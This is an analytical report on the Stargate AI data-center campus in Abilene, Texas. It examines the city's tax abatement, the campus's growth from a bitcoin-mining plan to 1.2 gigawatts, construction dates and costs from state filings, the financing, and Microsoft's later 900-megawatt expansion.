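One argument against the abatement is that the campus will create few jobs for the money invested. An investment of $47 billion for 400 jobs is $117.5 million per job, while Project Surf was to create a job for every $294,000. If the city's $22.6 million a year is what remains after an 85 percent abatement, the city is forgoing about $128 million a year, or about $320,000 per job, which is more than five times the minimum salary.

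Local officials compare the revenue with what they had before. Taylor County Judge Phil Crowley, who heads the county government, called the project "great for Taylor County taxpayers" in November 2024 and said the money would support emergency services and infrastructure. By that comparison, the $128 million was never available, because without the campus the site would have remained 800 acres of lightly taxed land outside the city limits. Fifteen percent of the tax on such an expensive campus is still a lot of money for a city of Abilene's size.

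The officials are right if the developers would have gone elsewhere without the abatement. If the developers would have come to Abilene anyway, the city gave up most of a very large tax bill for nothing. Neither side's argument rules out the possibility that a smaller abatement would have been enough.

The estimate of property tax revenue also omits costs to residents, such as higher rents for tenants. CoStar, a real estate data company, said that local news outlets had reported rising rents, but that the campus seemed to be keeping its community support. Mayor Weldon Hurt said that Microsoft's arrival would further strengthen the local economy.

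### Did the incentives decide the location?

Crusoe had been building for about eight months when the council approved the 85 percent abatement, so the abatement cannot have brought the first two buildings to Abilene. The agreements of 2021 and June 2024 could have influenced the decision to build them there. The council's vote could still have affected the other six buildings, but by then the developers had land, power and a construction site in Abilene, and moving would have been expensive.

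Projects in other counties provide some evidence of what the developers expect. The Caprock Courier reported that Lancium sought an abatement from Hall County for its campus near Turkey, where dozens of people attended a three-and-a-half-hour town hall. According to a 2026 document for a Crusoe project in Haskell County, north of Abilene, the developer would not build without an abatement. This is weak evidence, because the developer benefits from saying so and the county needs a justification for granting the abatement. The Haskell terms do exclude the part of the county's tax that repays its debts, so the developer was willing to pay that part in full.

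If Lancium and Crusoe ask for tax abatements wherever they build, an abatement does not explain why they chose Abilene over another town that would have offered one. They might still have rejected Abilene if it had refused. The city would forgo $128 million a year in tax, about 15 percent of the full campus's electricity bill, which is enough to matter in a choice between two sites that both had power. But few sites had a gigawatt of approved power, and a rival would have needed to offer that as well as a tax break.

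## How did a 200-megawatt plan become a 1.2-gigawatt AI campus, and how fast was it built?

Lancium had planned for more than a gigawatt in Abilene since 2021. The use of the power changed later, and the cost and pace changed with it. Lancium's 2021 figure of $2.4 billion comes to about $2.4 million per megawatt if it covered the full gigawatt. The DCOA's 2025 figure of $47 billion for 1.2 gigawatts comes to $39 million per megawatt, largely because AI chips cost far more than mining computers.

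| Date of promise | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Break ground by March 2022 | Mortenson began the first substation in May 2022 |
| December 2021 | A first facility of 100,000 square feet, largely for bitcoin mining | Crusoe began two AI buildings, 998,000 square feet in all, in mid-2024 |
| December 2021 | $2.4 billion over 20 years | A joint venture put $3.4 billion into the first two buildings alone |
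| July 2024 | 200 MW energized in 2025 | Building 1 opened in September 2025 and building 2 around December |
| May 2025 | 1.2 GW online by the end of 2025 | Two of the eight buildings were operating |
| March 2026 | Buildings 3 to 8 complete by the end of 2026 | Oracle had delivered four of them by September; Epoch AI estimates that the other two opened in November |
| March 2026 | First Microsoft building energized in mid-2027 | Under construction |

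### Two quiet years

Mortenson started building the substation two years before anyone started on a data center. When the Development Corporation of Abilene summed up Lancium's work in November 2024, it listed only developing the land and building the substation.

In their announcements, neither Lancium nor the DCOA gave a reason for the delay, but the most likely one is that bitcoin lost almost two-thirds of its value in 2022. Other things being equal, a mine's revenue per megawatt-hour falls in proportion to the coin's price, so a machine that broke even at a power price of $125 per megawatt-hour before the fall would break even at about $45 after it. A miner in that position has little reason to sign up for a new site. Lancium was also still building its first campus, at Fort Stockton.

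O'Brien reports that the developers changed and enlarged their designs after the AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They were probably working on the new plan by January 2024, when the DCOA's board had an amended agreement with Lancium on its agenda.

### From two buildings to eight

In July 2024, Crusoe (2024) announced a 200-megawatt AI data center on the campus, to be energized in 2025, and already planned to expand to the full 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a set of estimates based on satellite images, filings and company statements, dates the first land clearing to May 31, some weeks before the announcement.

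Lancium's existing work suited the new project well because the first substation could supply exactly what Crusoe's first two buildings needed, 100 megawatts each. The buildings did not have to wait for the larger substation.

Crusoe said each building could run up to 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. It later disclosed 50,000 per building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Power probably explains the difference. Each building has about 103 megawatts for computing equipment, which provides about 2 kilowatts per GPU if there are 50,000 but only about 1 kilowatt if there are 100,000.

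By November 2024, Crusoe was leasing about 90 acres from Lancium and building for a tenant that the Development Corporation of Abilene (DCOA) described only as a Fortune 100 company. On March 18, 2025, the DCOA announced the approval of up to eight buildings. The developers had registered the third building with the state almost five weeks earlier and planned to start construction on it on March 21.

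### Planned dates and costs

Texas developers must register large building projects with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, which checks them for disabled access. The forms, such as the *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) for building 1, give planned dates and estimated costs. The developers registered the shell (the structure, walls and roof) separately from the fit-out, which turns the shell into working data halls and offices. They registered buildings 1 and 2 as "Project Ludicrous" and buildings 3 to 8 as "Project Plaid", which the DCOA calls Project Radiance.

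| Registered work | Planned start | Planned completion | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1, shell | June 2024 | May 30, 2025 | $292 million |
| Building 1, fit-out | December 2024 | September 15, 2025 | $140 million |
| Building 2, fit-out | March 2025 | December 24, 2025 | $384 million |
| Buildings 3 and 4, shells | March 2025 | March 21, 2026 | $292 million each |
| Buildings 3 and 4, fit-outs | March 2025 | March 21, 2026 | $384 million each |
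| Building 5, shell | May 2025 | November 26, 2026 | $292 million |
| Buildings 6 and 7, shells | June 2025 | December 21, 2026 | $292 million each |
| Buildings 6 to 8, fit-outs | May and June 2025 | May 26 to June 22, 2026 | $384 million each |
| Buildings 9 and 10, shells | February and March 2026 | April 15 and May 3, 2027 | $6.3 billion each |
| Building 10, fit-out | May 2026 | November 11, 2027 | $6.3 billion |

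Some of these dates conflict. The developers told the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation that they would finish the inside of building 7 in early June 2026, more than six months before its shell. They may have entered a cautious date for the shell.

The cost figures are also incomplete. If the shell and fit-out cost $676 million for a typical building and less for building 1, all eight buildings would cost about $5.2 billion.

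### Who paid

The developers raised almost three times that amount. Crusoe's $3.4 billion joint venture paid for the first two buildings, and JPMorgan made a $2.3 billion construction loan. According to Sacra, the partners later enlarged the venture to $15 billion to build the other six, again with money from JPMorgan. If Sacra's total of $9.6 billion in JPMorgan debt includes the first loan, the bank lent about $7.3 billion more for the expansion.

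The $15 billion probably includes items missing from the state forms, such as the gas plant and much of the electrical and cooling equipment, but not the chips, because Oracle owns them. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the whole site at $31.2 billion, apparently including the chips, which is still well below the DCOA's $47 billion.

Lancium separately raised a $600 million debt package in 2025 to spend on its campuses, beginning with Abilene. Santander structured and underwrote the package, according to JSA's *Lancium Powering the AI Future With $600M for Clean Campus Development*. It equals 4 percent of what the joint venture raised for the buildings.

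### When the buildings opened

A data center can look finished months before it does any computing. The builders complete the shell and connect the power and cooling, and then the tenant installs and tests the computers. Companies announce that a building is "energized", "live" or "delivered" at different stages, so their dates for Abilene are easy to misread.

Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia computers in June 2025, when building 1 was nearly finished. On September 30 Crusoe announced that the data center was live, 15 days after the planned end of the fit-out and 16 months after the first land clearing.

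A satellite image from four days before Crusoe's announcement shows trucks and construction equipment still around building 2, although Baxtel's *OpenAI* page and other sources date the first two buildings to that September. Epoch AI estimates that building 2 opened on December 24, but it took that date from the state registration, so the estimate is not an independent check on whether the work was on time. The building did look finished in an image from mid-January.

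In March 2026 Crusoe said it had built and energized the first two buildings in under a year. This can only refer to the time until they received power, because building 2 took almost 19 months to open.

Lancium's own forecast was much further off. In slides from May 2025, the company wrote that it had 1.2 gigawatts under contract in Abilene, "online by YE2025". At the end of that year, two buildings were operating, with 206 megawatts of computing equipment.

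Lancium supplies power, not computers, so it may have meant only that the grid connection would be ready. The connection was also late, by about three months. The 1-gigawatt substation was close to completion in mid-January 2026, and Mortenson finished energizing it in March, according to Baxtel. State registrations already made the forecast doubtful when Lancium issued it. In April 2025 the developers had told the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation that the shell of building 5 would be complete in November 2026, and those of buildings 6 and 7 in December 2026.

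Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from the outside on March 24, 2026, three days after their planned date, and Epoch AI's April report counted them as operating. But Oracle wrote on April 22 that 200 megawatts were operational in Abilene, which is the capacity of only the first two buildings. Epoch AI now estimates late May for the start of operations at Buildings 3 and 4.

On September 10, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, with 618 megawatts, or 75 percent of the total capacity, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. He also said GPT-6 Astra, a recently released OpenAI model, was trained in Abilene.

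Oracle's chip deliveries support the claim about six buildings. Magouyrk said Oracle had delivered 131,000 GPUs in Abilene in the quarter that ended in August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, which works out to about 69,000 for the earlier quarter. The total of about 200,000 is enough for buildings 3 to 6 at 50,000 each. Epoch AI's estimate for building 4 seems slightly early, because 69,000 GPUs by the end of May would have filled building 3 and less than half of building 4.

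The status of buildings 7 and 8 is less certain. They had roofs by late July, but workers were still fitting them out, and Oracle gave no date for them in September. Epoch AI extrapolated its estimate of November 1 from building 3. In March, building 8 looked about as far along as building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI added the seven months it thought building 3 had needed from that point. Epoch AI's own later date for building 3 makes the gap eight months, which moves the estimate to late November.

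Oracle has confirmed 618 megawatts of computing equipment in six buildings, and the figure is probably 824 in eight buildings by now or will be soon. With cooling and other uses included, a data center typically draws about 1.3 times the power of its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The campus would therefore draw about 800 megawatts with six buildings and 1,070 with eight, so even when finished it may not need its full 1,200 megawatts.

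If the last two buildings did open in November, the developers went from clearing land to more than a gigawatt in about two years and five months. Epoch AI found that other large sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt. Abilene is near the middle of that range, which seems inconsistent with Crusoe's description of "a velocity the industry has never seen".

### How Microsoft became the tenant next door

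Buildings 9 and 10 were originally meant for OpenAI. In September 2025 the Stargate partners announced a possible 600-megawatt expansion, according to The Manila Times' *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan* (2026). The developers registered the two buildings with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation that December, more than three months before Microsoft's arrival became public. They listed the same tenant contact as for buildings 1 and 2, which suggests that they still expected Oracle to rent the new buildings.

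The talks failed early in 2026. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that they had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said only that the company had considered expanding but chose to put the capacity elsewhere.

According to The Information, OpenAI had declined the expansion several weeks before Bloomberg's report. Oracle still planned to expand for a different AI customer, then dropped that plan too, so OpenAI's change of mind doesn't fully explain Oracle's decision. Financing may have been the reason, and Oracle's relations with the builder, Crusoe, may also have played a part. Stocktwits' *Oracle, OpenAI Scrap Texas AI Data Center Expansion Plans* mentions reported friction between the two companies over the site's reliability, but this account is second-hand and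 gives no details.

Crusoe soon found a tenant. Meta considered leasing the site, and Nvidia helped to arrange the discussions. On March 24, less than three weeks after Bloomberg's report, Shih (2026), in *OpenAI, Oracle Cloud stop expanding further on Stargate data centre in Abilene*, noted reports that Microsoft would lease 700 megawatts. Crusoe confirmed the deal on March 27 but gave the size as 900 megawatts. The two figures are probably compatible, because the two buildings will have 672 megawatts of computing equipment (336 each), and cooling and other uses would account for most of the rest of the 900.

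The 900 megawatts are on top of the original 1.2 gigawatts. Microsoft is not taking over any of the first eight buildings, and its site will have its own power plant. The new buildings will also be much denser, each with more than three times as much electricity for computing as an earlier building in about one and a half times the floor area.

The registered cost of $6.3 billion per building probably covers the whole building, including the fit-out. For a shell alone it would be about $8,500 per square foot, compared with about $600 for the earlier shells. The developers also gave the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation the same figure for the fit-out of building 10, so they probably entered the full cost on both forms, in which case adding the two would count it twice. The developers also registered a $180 million central building for the Microsoft site, due in June 2027.

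Only the shells are due to be finished in spring 2027. Crusoe expects to energize the first building in mid-2027, and the fit-out of building 10 is due to continue until November. Building 1 opened about two weeks after its planned fit-out date, but buildings 3 and 4 opened two months or more after theirs. If building 10 is delayed as long as buildings 3 and 4 were, Microsoft would not have both buildings in use until early 2028.
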